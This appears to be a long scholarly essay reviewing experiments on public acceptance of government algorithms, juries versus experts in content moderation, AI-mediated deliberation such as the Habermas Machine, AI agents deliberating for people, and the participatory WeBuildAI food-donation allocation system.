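If asked directly, people may say that they want an algorithm to be accurate, open to inspection and designed with the public's help, which doesn't help an office that can't provide all three. A conjoint experiment, a method from market research, makes people choose between two products shown side by side, such as chocolate bars that differ in sweetness and calories. The researcher varies the features between pairs, usually at random, and works out from thousands of choices how much each feature counts.

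In the standard model, each feature has a number, and a product's utility *U* is the sum of its features' numbers. The share of people who choose product A over product B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*U*(A) − *U*(B))). This share is 50% if the utilities are equal and 73% if A's is higher by 1. Dividing one feature's number by another's shows how much of the second feature people would trade for one unit of the first.

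König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) used this method in Germany for *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*. The first study had about 600 participants and covered software that predicts where burglaries will happen. The second had 2,661 participants and added software that predicts skin cancer. Each participant saw ten pairs of algorithms and could also choose to have no algorithm. Effectiveness meant the true positive rate, which is the share of actual burglaries or cancers that the algorithm predicts.

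| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None | Stakeholders give their opinions | Stakeholders are asked for their consent |
| Transparency | Only the software company knows how it works | The organisation using it knows the general logic | Independent experts test it thoroughly |
| True positive rate (low range) | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| True positive rate (high range, second study only) | 85% | 90% | 95% |
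| Yearly cost per household | €6 | €12 | €18 |

Effectiveness mattered most to respondents. In the first study, each extra percentage point in the true positive rate added about 0.15 to an algorithm's utility. Letting the police see the system's general logic added 0.68, about as much as a 4.5-point increase in the true positive rate.

Suppose a town has to choose between two burglary systems that cost the same and involve no stakeholders. The first predicts 5 burglaries in every 100, and the police understand how it works. The second predicts 10, but only the manufacturer understands it. The second system gains 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 from its better predictions and the first gains 0.68 from its transparency, so 52% of people would choose the second. If the second system predicted 15 burglaries, its lead would grow to 0.82 and about 70% would choose it.

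Involvement mattered less to people than transparency, so they would have given it up for an even smaller improvement. Asking stakeholders for their consent made an algorithm no more attractive than asking for their opinions, even though stakeholders can stop a project only if their consent is required. Independent testing made an algorithm no more attractive than letting the police see its general logic.

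König and colleagues conclude that citizens will trade away both features for small gains in effectiveness, but the gains aren't obviously small. Going from 5 predicted burglaries to 9.5 nearly doubles the system's effectiveness. People who saw the high range valued transparency at a little over 6 points. If an algorithm finds 85 of every 100 skin cancers, 6 more would be 40% of those it misses. Someone could think independent testing very important and still give it up for a gain that large.

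A more serious problem is that the true positive rate does not count false alarms. A model that flags everybody has a true positive rate of 100%. In the invented welfare example, lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.4 raises the rate from 60% to 90% without improving the model, and puts 15 more honest people under investigation. A respondent who saw only the rate would think the algorithm was better. König's team left out other measures to keep the task simple. But a welfare jury would discuss how many false alarms to accept, so respondents gave up their say without seeing one of the main things they might have wanted to influence.

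The weights also depend on which options people saw. Respondents offered algorithms with rates of 5% to 15% were no more likely to reject them than respondents offered rates of 85% to 95%. People seem to have ranked the options they were shown without any fixed idea of how good an algorithm should be. The experiment is decent evidence that people value performance more than a say in design, but poor evidence about how little say they would tolerate.

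### Recourse and a say in the design

Americans in another conjoint experiment cared a good deal about procedure. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 adults to judge five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme, with nine features varied at random. People found an algorithm more acceptable if it came with explanations of its decisions, notice that it was in use, the option of a hearing and a human involved in the decision. Accuracy had the most effect on how efficient they thought the algorithm was, while policy area had the most effect on how fair and acceptable they found it. The researchers had also expected stakeholder engagement to help, but they don't list it among the features that raised acceptability.

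These results are more consistent with the German ones than they first appear. Hearings and explanations are forms of recourse: they let a person do something about a decision in her own case. None of the features in the German experiments did that. Stakeholder involvement gives some people influence over the rule, and expert testing may reveal a bias, but neither helps a person who thinks the algorithm has misjudged her.

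Recourse and a say in the design also protect people from different harms. Even if every hearing reached the right answer, a cut-off of 0.4 would put all 25 honest people through an investigation first, while a cut-off of 0.7 would spare 15 of them. But a jury that chose 0.7 would not help the 10 honest people whom the model still flagged.

It would make sense for people to want recourse more than a say in the design. Every resident of a town of 100,000 could have a hearing, but each has about one chance in 4,000 of sitting on a jury of 24. Most people who value public input into the design must therefore value input from other people.

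Gilad Abiri, who proposed public constitutions for AI, doubts that recourse is enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes how social media companies have copied the forms of law, with written rules, professional moderators and appeals. Meta, which owns Facebook, has an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions much as a court does. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary, but argues that they can't justify giving a company so much power over public speech. Abiri thinks such power is justified only if the public can see itself as the author of the rules.

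### Juries and experts on Facebook

If Abiri is right, users should respond well when ordinary users make decisions instead of the company. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) expected much the same in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that might break the site's rules on hate speech, misinformation or inciting violence, choosing mostly posts that had divided opinion in an earlier survey. Each participant saw four posts and was told whether Facebook had removed or kept each one. Each was also told that a paid contractor had made one of the decisions, an algorithm another, a panel of experts the third and a jury of Facebook users the fourth. The researchers had assigned every decision at random, and told participants this only at the end.

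Participants then answered five questions, including whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their combined answers gave a score with a 20-point range. The expert panel scored 1.7 points above the jury and 1.8 above the algorithm. The other differences, including the panel's lead over contractors, could have been due to chance.

Agreement with the decision mattered much more, as it did in the Swedish experiments on political decisions. Each step up a five-point agreement scale added almost 1.9 points to the legitimacy score, slightly more than replacing a jury with experts did. Moving from one end of the scale to the other added about 7.4 points. One of the five legitimacy questions asked whether people were satisfied with the way the process had handled the post, which must account for some of this effect, but Pan and colleagues found a consistent pattern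 when they analysed the questions separately.

The experiment also tested whether any of the processes made it easier for people to accept a decision they disagreed with, as losers' consent requires. Neither the jury nor the experts noticeably softened the effect of an unwelcome decision. With only 93 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so this is weak evidence against juries.

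In their explanations, about 30% of people worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought the selection wasn't rigorous enough. One participant objected that jurors "could be just about anybody", although supporters of random selection like it for roughly that reason. Hardly anyone gave independence from Facebook as a reason for trusting a jury. Half the participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four processes, but slightly more people called it the least trustworthy than the most trustworthy. Those who found it least trustworthy often thought it couldn't understand context.

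These jurors applied Facebook's rules to a single post and had no say over the rules. A comparable jury in the welfare office would decide whether one claimant had committed fraud. Many people who wanted trained staff to make that decision might still want residents to choose the cut-off. Pan and colleagues suggest that platforms have an independent expert panel draft the moderation guidelines, but their experiment doesn't test that, because every process in it applied existing guidelines.

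In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 Chinese respondents to imagine that an AI system was calculating their welfare subsidy and that a group of citizens, experts or political leaders oversaw it. Respondents trusted the arrangement most when citizens oversaw the system, though the advantage over experts was less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that Chinese respondents see experts as close to the government, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, the Facebook experiment does not show that people generally want experts rather than citizens in charge of AI. They may want experts to make individual decisions and citizens to oversee the system.

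### More trust and less control

People can also come to trust a government more while feeling that they have less control over it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the UK about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each of the three, respondents read one of five descriptions. One described human officials doing the work, as they do now. Another described AI doing it and listed the benefits. The other three listed the same benefits, but each added a different risk: that the state would become unable to manage without AI, that people couldn't properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

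| Description | Average feeling of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but people can't properly challenge it | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but its workings are opaque | 5.43 |

Describing only the benefits of AI raised trust in government by half a point, even though people felt slightly less in control. When the description also included any of the three risks, trust fell below its level with human officials and people felt much less in control. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

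Wuttke and colleagues did not test any remedies. Appeals might restore a feeling of control to people worried about challenging decisions, and a jury with the power to withdraw a system might reassure people worried about dependence. The experiment's results do make the German trade-offs look less stable. König's respondents gave up transparency for fairly little in return after reading that bias might go unnoticed without it. The British respondents spent at least 30 seconds on each description, some of which discussed opacity at length, and many of these respondents turned against AI altogether. How much people want control over a system seems to depend on how much they have heard about what could go wrong.

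### No direct test of deliberation

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether people accept a model's values more readily after a mini-public has deliberated over them. The Irish and Belgian experiments did test this for basic income and transport.

The largest recent experiment on AI policy did not test participation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) gave 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical regulations to choose between. The regulations differed in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Prioritizing safety made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation. Putting governments rather than firms in charge made them only about 3 points more likely to choose it, and Brazilians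 slightly preferred firms. Here too, people cared more about a policy's aims than about who was in control. This is somewhat encouraging for companies whose values are popular, but less so for those hoping that a good procedure will win support for unpopular values.

Other studies reverse the question or survey different people. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) compares two ways of collecting the public's values for a chatbot, but the people who rated the processes had taken part in them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) is about whether seeing other people's experiences makes a decision seem more legitimate.

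The missing experiment could adapt the design of *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), in which online workers read one of 24 accounts of how an algorithm had been developed. Each worker then received a randomly assigned pass or fail for a qualification, presented as the algorithm's decision, and rated how fair it was. A researcher could replace the 24 accounts with three, in which analysts chose the cut-off, a jury chose it, or a jury recommended a different one and the office ignored it. The accounts would have to state the number of false alarms, and some respondents should be people who have claimed benefits. The results would show whether a jury's involvement affects how fair the decision seems to people the model has just turned down.

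### Whether low demand counts against participation

If further experiments confirm that most people would give up a say in an algorithm's design for a few points of effectiveness, that would weaken the case for participation as a way to get buy-in. An agency that wants people to accept its model would do better to improve the model and offer hearings. The finding would also strengthen Himmelreich's objection about resources, since a jury costs money that the agency could spend on things the public wants more.

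Whether low public demand for participation counts against its normative value depends on why participation is supposed to be valuable. If a jury's job is to catch serious mistakes, such as a model that flags people with foreign surnames, demand is almost irrelevant. Few people ask for lift cables to be inspected, but the inspections still make them safer. König and colleagues similarly argue that governments need firm rules to protect transparency because citizens are unlikely to insist on it.

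Public demand for participation matters more if, as Gutmann and Thompson hold, officials owe people a hearing, because people can often waive what they are owed. A claimant who would rather get her money a day sooner than attend a meeting has done nothing wrong, and it would be odd to say that the office disrespected her by agreeing. But she can waive only her own claim, and conjoint experiments on representative samples average over everybody, including the many people the system will never flag.

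An average can hide large differences. Suppose that 95% of residents would give up their say for 2 points of effectiveness, while the other 5%, who often claim benefits, would want 20 points. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 points. If an office offered a gain of 3 points, the trade would appear fair, but the gain would be far less than the people most exposed to the model would accept. König's team found no consistent differences by age, gender, personality or knowledge of algorithms, but they acknowledge that people whom an algorithm has harmed may think differently. For *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) surveyed 17,000 people in 16 countries and found some sign of a divide, with less support for government algorithms among people on low incomes.

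A conjoint experiment also makes effectiveness and participation look more opposed than they are. Before anyone can say that a model catches 90% of frauds, somebody has to decide what counts as fraud and whether catching it is the right goal. A resident who prefers the more effective model has accepted those decisions, probably without knowing that anyone made them.

Manin would add that these surveys record the kind of unformed preference that deliberation is meant to improve. König's team kept respondents who averaged at least five seconds per choice, and five seconds is too little time to form a view about policing. This reply is fair, but if defenders of deliberation dismiss every preference against it as uninformed, no evidence could count against them. They could avoid this by putting the trade-off to a mini-public that includes people the model is likely to flag. Members would see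 the false alarms as well as the true positive rate, and hear what a jury would cost. If most of them, including most of those likely to be flagged, still preferred the better model to a say in its design, the office would have a good reason not to hold further juries.

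## Experiments on AI-assisted deliberation and on seeing other people's reasons

Most of the survey experiments described a deliberation in a sentence or two. A few research teams have instead played people recordings of those who disagree with them or used AI to help groups find common ground. In the newest work, AI agents hold the discussion on people's behalf.

### Hearing from the other side

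Suppose the welfare office let the woman under investigation listen to people explaining why they wanted a cut-off of 0.4. She might still disagree with them but view the decision more favorably. Suyash Fulay, Prerna Ravi and colleagues tested this idea with 181 Americans in *AI and Collective Decisions*. Participants voted on a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants over foreign ones, then learned whether each proposal had passed.

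The experiment had four groups of 42 to 48 people. About a week earlier, two of the groups had spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives, their work and their views on these topics. One interviewed group and one group that had not been interviewed explored a display of other people's experiences before seeing each result. Each cartoon figure in the display stood for someone who had given an interview, and its horizontal position showed a language model's prediction of how strongly that person would support the proposal. Participants in these two groups had to open the profiles of one likely opponent, one likely supporter and someone in between, and could play clips of those people talking about their lives. On average, they listened to about six minutes of recordings.

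Every result went against the participant, because the researchers wanted to study losers' consent. The table shows how many standard deviations each group differed from the group with neither interview nor display. The last column adds up the experiment's separate estimates.

| | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
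| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The display had large effects on trust and understanding. Its effect on willingness to comply is less certain (*p* = 0.06), with a 90% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The display made almost no difference to whether people said they would adhere to decisions they disagreed with, a question that comes especially close to losers' consent. As in the Irish and Belgian experiments on mini-publics, acceptance changed less than people's opinion of the process.

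The display didn't change people's support for the three policies. They viewed the process more favorably while still believing the decision was wrong, as losers' consent requires. But the comparison favors the display, since the other groups saw only the majority's decision and a brief justification. A page of written reasons might have worked as well. The experiment can't separate the effect of hearing people's voices from that of learning their stories or seeing the spread of opinion.

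The interview made people feel heard, but the display then raised their trust by only 0.18 standard deviations, instead of 0.71. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so took losing harder. That would be a problem for an office that invites claimants to contribute in the hope of winning their support. The evidence is weak, though, because the groups may have differed from the start. Everyone in the interview groups had agreed to come back a week later, while the researchers recruited new people for the other groups.

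### A result fixed in advance

The researchers fixed each result to go against the participant's own opinion, so no group of people had made the decisions that these participants came to trust. The researchers told supporters of the $30 minimum wage that it had failed and opponents that it had passed.

The researchers changed the crowd's average support by choosing which profiles to show. They did not move the figures to new positions, because participants might have noticed the manipulation if a person who spoke warmly about higher wages appeared among the opponents. They gave each profile a probability of selection and kept these probabilities as equal as they could while pushing the average towards a target. Suppose there are four profiles with support of 20, 40, 60 and 80, which average 50. To raise the average to 60, this method picks them with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.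 To lower it to 40, it reverses the order of the probabilities. In the experiment, supporters of the minimum wage saw a crowd whose average support was 41 out of 100, while opponents saw one with an average of 63.

The views in the display all came from real people, but the overall impression was misleading. Two people who disagreed about the minimum wage would each have been led to think they were in the minority, which couldn't be true of both.

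This was a reasonable way to study losers on both sides, but it also means that visibility raised perceived legitimacy even though there was no real collective decision. Among people who gave no interview, the display raised agreement that the votes were legitimate by almost 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. One participant who did not see the display correctly suspected that the process was rigged. The display combined genuine recordings with percentages from a skewed sample. One participant who saw it wondered whether the percentages were real, but found it reassuring to hear their own recording among the profiles.

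A welfare office could mislead claimants in the same way by playing them sincere testimony from people who favour strict checks. This would not count as giving reasons under Gutmann and Thompson's argument, because the testimony played no part in the decision. Visibility gives people good reason to accept a result only if they can check what they see. For example, an independent body could draw the profiles at random and publish the full count, and participants could confirm that the count included their votes. A follow-up experiment could show some people a random sample and others a skewed one, then tell half of each group how the researchers chose it. This would test whether people who know how the sample was chosen trust a random one more than a skewed one.

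### The Habermas Machine

Participants in that experiment never talked to each other, but other researchers have used AI to improve conversations between people. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents put their case, though neither changed their position on policy.

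AI can also help before a discussion starts. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first thought through their views with a chatbot instructed not to steer them. Their groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of deliberative quality than groups that did not reflect beforehand, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members reflected without help. A difference of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen group that used the chatbot would outscore a randomly chosen group that did not reflect about 59% of the time. The benefit was greatest where members disagreed.

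Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does more, because it writes the group's conclusion. Tessler (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK, who worked in groups of up to five. A deliberation takes about 15 minutes and goes as follows:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
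2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. Members rank those drafts, and the winner becomes the group's statement.
6. Members write critiques of the statement, and the system uses them to draft and select revised versions.
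7. Members rank the revisions, then choose between the best of them and the original winner.

Most of the benefit came from the simulated election in steps 3 and 4. A language model that wrote only one summary would skip this election.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements. Groups were also less divided after the process. Sharing opinions without a mediator had no such effect, so the change didn't come merely from learning what others thought. Tessler's team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the UK population.

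In these experiments, the mediator's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority's critiques extra weight, although it would have been easy to build a mediator that recorded only the majority's view. These results are a good sign for minorities such as benefit claimants, at least in small groups whose members all take part in good faith.

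But participants were only judging text. A group of five could agree on a new voting age without anyone, inside or outside the group, having to live with it. A group can also endorse a statement more strongly because it is vaguer rather than fairer. So these experiments are fairly good evidence that AI can help people find wording they agree on, but weak evidence that it would lead people on the losing side to accept a binding decision.

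The machine takes seconds where a human mediator takes minutes, which has raised hopes of much larger deliberations. Its designers have since suggested dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results ten at a time. But if each stage followed its majority, a minority of 216 residents could decide the outcome for all 1,000. They would need to be six of the ten people at six of the ten tables in six of the ten clusters. Random allocation would make that very unlikely, but an organiser who assigned residents to tables could arrange it.

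### What the mediator's design decides

A mediator that seems neutral still depends on choices about values. For example, five jurors, two of them benefit claimants, might be considering three draft statements. Draft A adopts the cut-off of 0.4. Draft B adopts it on the condition that people still receive their advances during an investigation. Draft C keeps the cut-off at 0.7 for a year, followed by a review. The table shows the system's prediction of each juror's satisfaction with each draft, out of 10.

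| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Juror 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Juror 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Juror 4 (claimant) | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Juror 5 (claimant) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Lowest | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The system can make different choices from the same jurors' opinions, depending on its rule. If it counts rankings, it chooses A, which three jurors put first. If it maximises average satisfaction, it chooses B, and if it protects whoever would be least satisfied, it chooses C. The Habermas Machine counts rankings, while an earlier version used rules ranging from maximising total satisfaction to considering only the least satisfied member. If the system predicts the rankings of people who write in non-standard English less accurately, those people have less influence, even though every ranking counts equally.

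Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, argues that the machine reflects a narrow idea of democracy, in which agreement is the aim and people take part alone and in private, only giving opinions and rating the results. A language model also generated the questions from a few examples, and the designers removed any that seemed likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies. Palomo Hernández adds that Google stands to gain if the public comes to see AI as good for democracy and so demands less regulation. Google's interest is a reason for others to repeat the experiments, which they can do because the team published its questions and data, but it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

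The worry about agreement is more serious. Suppose two of the five jurors want the office to stop using a fraud model. A mediator looking for common ground might propose that checks should be "accurate, quick and respectful". Everyone could endorse that, and the record would omit the main dispute. A claimant who writes her opinion in private also can't find out that another juror has had the same trouble, so the two can't join forces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes two related criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and never as its goal. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that treating democracy's problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them.

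Designers could partly address this by having the mediator record disagreements. For example, it might write that the group wants quick checks but is split on whether to use a model. This would help only if the system didn't also reward drafts for winning everyone's approval, because people may well prefer a draft that hides the split.

A broader reply is that human mediators also have values, and nobody can inspect those line by line. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains that any large platform must choose which ideas to show to whom, since no participant can read thousands of them. "Inclusion" has no single mathematical definition that would settle the choice. Grossi thinks that stating the definition openly is the only way to build confidence in such a platform. Openness does help, since a jury could use the table above to choose a rule,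 whereas a facilitator who always defers to the most upset person may not realize it. But stating the rule for counting rankings doesn't reveal how a language model words its drafts, which may matter as much.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, would let AI summarise what thousands of people have written, keep discussions civil and help people reflect, but not draw conclusions for them. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a deliberation. The Habermas Machine is a borderline case by this standard, because it writes the conclusion but leaves people free to criticise and reject it. A jury that met for four days and used the machine to draft its report would still have the arguments, the friendships and the chance to organise that five people typing alone for 15 minutes would mostly lack.

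### Using one model to legitimate another

Using an AI mediator to decide how a fraud model should work is somewhat circular. If a model's values need public deliberation to be legitimate, so do the mediator's. The deliberation about the mediator might then need its own mediator, and so on.

Human procedures face the same regress, because a vote can't justify the rules for voting. People stop it by starting with rules they can understand and change later. A jury could do the same with an AI mediator if its members could check the mediator's work without relying on it. They could read each other's original opinions, compare them with the draft, and take the final vote on paper. A jury of 24 can do this in an afternoon, but a panel of 10,000 can't, and organisers most want AI for panels of that size.

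Shared bias is harder to deal with. If a company holds a public consultation on what its chatbot should refuse to discuss and uses the same model to mediate, the topics the model already avoids could drop out of the consultation. Anthis and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they had to drop 53 of their 6,000 simulated discussions of AI policy because the models refused to discuss biological research. That is under 1%, but the losses were all on one subject, which a panel on refusals would need to discuss.

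Influence also depended on which model represented a person. Of the five models, agents built on Claude Opus 5 moved the group's budget closest to what their person wanted, and agents built on Mistral Large had the least influence. Two people with identical opinions could therefore have had unequal influence because their agents came from different companies. The differences were smaller when all the agents came from Google's Gemini family, but if everyone uses agents from one developer, they also share that developer's blind spots.

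Organisers could test for this by giving the same opinions to AI mediators from several developers and to a human mediator. If the conclusions differed, the choice of mediator would be partly deciding the outcome. Matching conclusions would be weaker evidence than they seem, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes and so lack the independence that Condorcet's voters need. Companies that use software to sort the public's suggestions for a chatbot's rules have particular reason to run this test and to let outsiders run it.

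### Agents that deliberate for people

AI mediators save organisers time, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. The paper proposes that AI representatives do this for them.

Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this with 746 Americans. Participants helped divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. They each went through three processes in random order, with a different topic for each process. In one, they joined a text discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy on its own.

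Participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single system 6.1. They rated the agents' discussion about as fair as one they joined themselves. Using a questionnaire about each process, the researchers calculate that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. When people compared the three processes side by side, the agents closed only a little over half of it.

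Even the direct discussion included only one human, who talked to four AI agents playing invented people. So the experiment doesn't show that agents are nearly as good as a conversation among citizens. When asked to compare the two, participants split evenly, but they had tried only one. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately. Some still felt they had lost control, and one wrote that the agent "was steamrolled". Four in five were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate such a system to gain influence.

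The agents' behaviour also gave some support to the complaint about neutralised conflict. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents speaking for simulated people drafted policies on how to govern swarms of AI agents. They agreed so readily that the discussions ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because, with a fixed sum, more money for one priority means less for another. Real people might also have agreed on a loosely worded policy. But a welfare office that asked agents for a statement of principles could easily mistake the agents' ready agreement for public consensus.

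### Whether an agent can consent for someone

Suppose the woman under investigation had an agent, and it accepted the cut-off of 0.4. Whether she had consented would depend on what she had authorised it to do. A lawyer can settle a case for a client who has agreed to the terms, or who has set limits and left the rest to the lawyer. A settlement doesn't bind the client merely because the lawyer correctly guessed what she would like.

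An agent that only predicts a person's opinion can get it wrong. The language model in Fulay's experiment correctly judged whether people supported a proposal 82% of the time. At that accuracy, an office that relied on predictions for 100 people would misjudge about 18 of them. Even a perfect prediction would show only that the person would have agreed if asked. Saward criticises this kind of hypothetical agreement in Cohen's theory, and the office would have less excuse for relying on it because it could phone the person and ask.

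An agent that interviews a person first has a better claim to speak for her, but her opinion may still change, as Manin would expect. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people whose agents spoke for them changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average during the process. By the end, they no longer fully held the opinions their agents had started from. If the agents' arguments changed their minds, the process worked as deliberation should. But because their opinions had changed, they needed to see the result before anyone counted them as agreeing to it.

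Asking her to approve every agreement would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. She could set limits in advance, for example by letting the agent accept any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.8. Her consent would then cover 0.7 but not 0.4, and the office would have to ask her about any cut-off below 0.6. Giving every claimant an agent would also reduce the problem that a jury of 24 leaves almost everyone out. Lafont could still object that the claimants were deferring blindly, this time to software, unless they could read the arguments and overrule their agents.

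If the office skips the interview and simulates a claimant from her age, sex and postcode, she hasn't taken part. The simulation might still help the office find out which cut-offs claimants are likely to resist, and why, before a real jury meets. But it can't replace her agreement, and an office that reported it as participation would be telling her that she had accepted something she had never heard of.

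## Systems built and maintained with their users: food donation and Wikipedia

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and its volunteers drive it to pantries, shelters and other non-profits. Some years before anyone asked chatbots to deliberate for people, some of those involved in the charity's work helped researchers build a much simpler system to represent them, an algorithm to decide where each donation should go. Wikipedia's editors went further and helped to run the models that check their edits. Such influence is unusual. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects in which only 10% involved stakeholders in design tasks such as choosing a model or its inputs.

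### Models that vote on where food goes

Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue matched donations to charities by hand, and each had more than 100 to place on a busy day. A fifth of the charities ended up with 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned this. Dispatchers tended to pick places they remembered sending food to recently. But giving more to needier charities could mean longer drives, because donors are often in wealthier areas.

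In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to settle that trade-off. Over a year they worked with three staff, eight people from charities that receive food, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented charities should get a donation. The charities differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since their last donation and several other factors. The researchers had chosen the factors that came up most often in earlier interviews and had reliable data.

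Software then estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. Suppose every factor runs from 0 to 1, and a volunteer's answers imply a weight of 2 on poverty and −1 on travel time. A charity with poverty of 0.6 and travel time of 0.5 scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. One with poverty of 0.2 and travel time of 0.1 scores 0.3, so her model would send the food to the poorer, more distant charity.

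Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten chose the model trained on their answers to represent them and five chose their own rule. One charity worker kept his rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers to new questions, while the trained model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. A staff member chose the trained model. Her written rule favoured poor areas, but her answers favoured short drives, and she decided the answers were closer to what mattered in practice. Her rule and her answers led to different models, as Ana, Ben and Chloe's reasons and verdicts did, but here the conflict was within one person.

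When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible charities, and the system combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Borda count. As Lee and colleagues define it, a voter ranking *m* options gives *m* − 1 points to their first choice, *m* − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0. Suppose three models rank three charities A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2.

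| | Points from three models | Points from two models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Charity B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Charity C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B gets the food, although three of the five models put A first. This is defensible because B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of two. But if C is closed that day, A wins by 3 points to 2, even though no participant has changed their mind about A or B. The majority could fairly object that C's presence changed the result when C would have received nothing either way.

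Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought it should depend on people's roles. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the staff, 24% to the receiving charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three staff members took part, each of them had about 15 votes out of 100, while each charity representative had 3. Nearly everyone, including people outside the staff, ranked the staff first because the staff knew the whole operation.

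The people who ate the food had no votes. Charity workers spoke for them because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for the recipients, who generally didn't know how the food had reached them. Lee and colleagues treat this as a gap to fill in later work. The people left out had the most at stake, as did the patients missing from Oregon's health-care meetings.

### Fairer results on past donations

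The system shows dispatchers the 12 highest-scoring charities and leaves the choice to them. For each charity, it displays the Borda score next to the highest possible score, the average rank that each group's models gave it, and any factor on which it stands out, such as a high poverty rate. Participants liked having a person make the final decision. Seven also wanted to see each group's first choice, because a compromise list often included none of those choices.

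The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 to see what it would have done. The Gini index in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every charity gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one charity gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of charities | about 5% | about 20% |
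| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In this simulation, the algorithm sent food to poorer areas and also shortened the drives, so the feared trade-off hardly existed. But the simulation didn't test whether the charities would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have signed up to deliver it.

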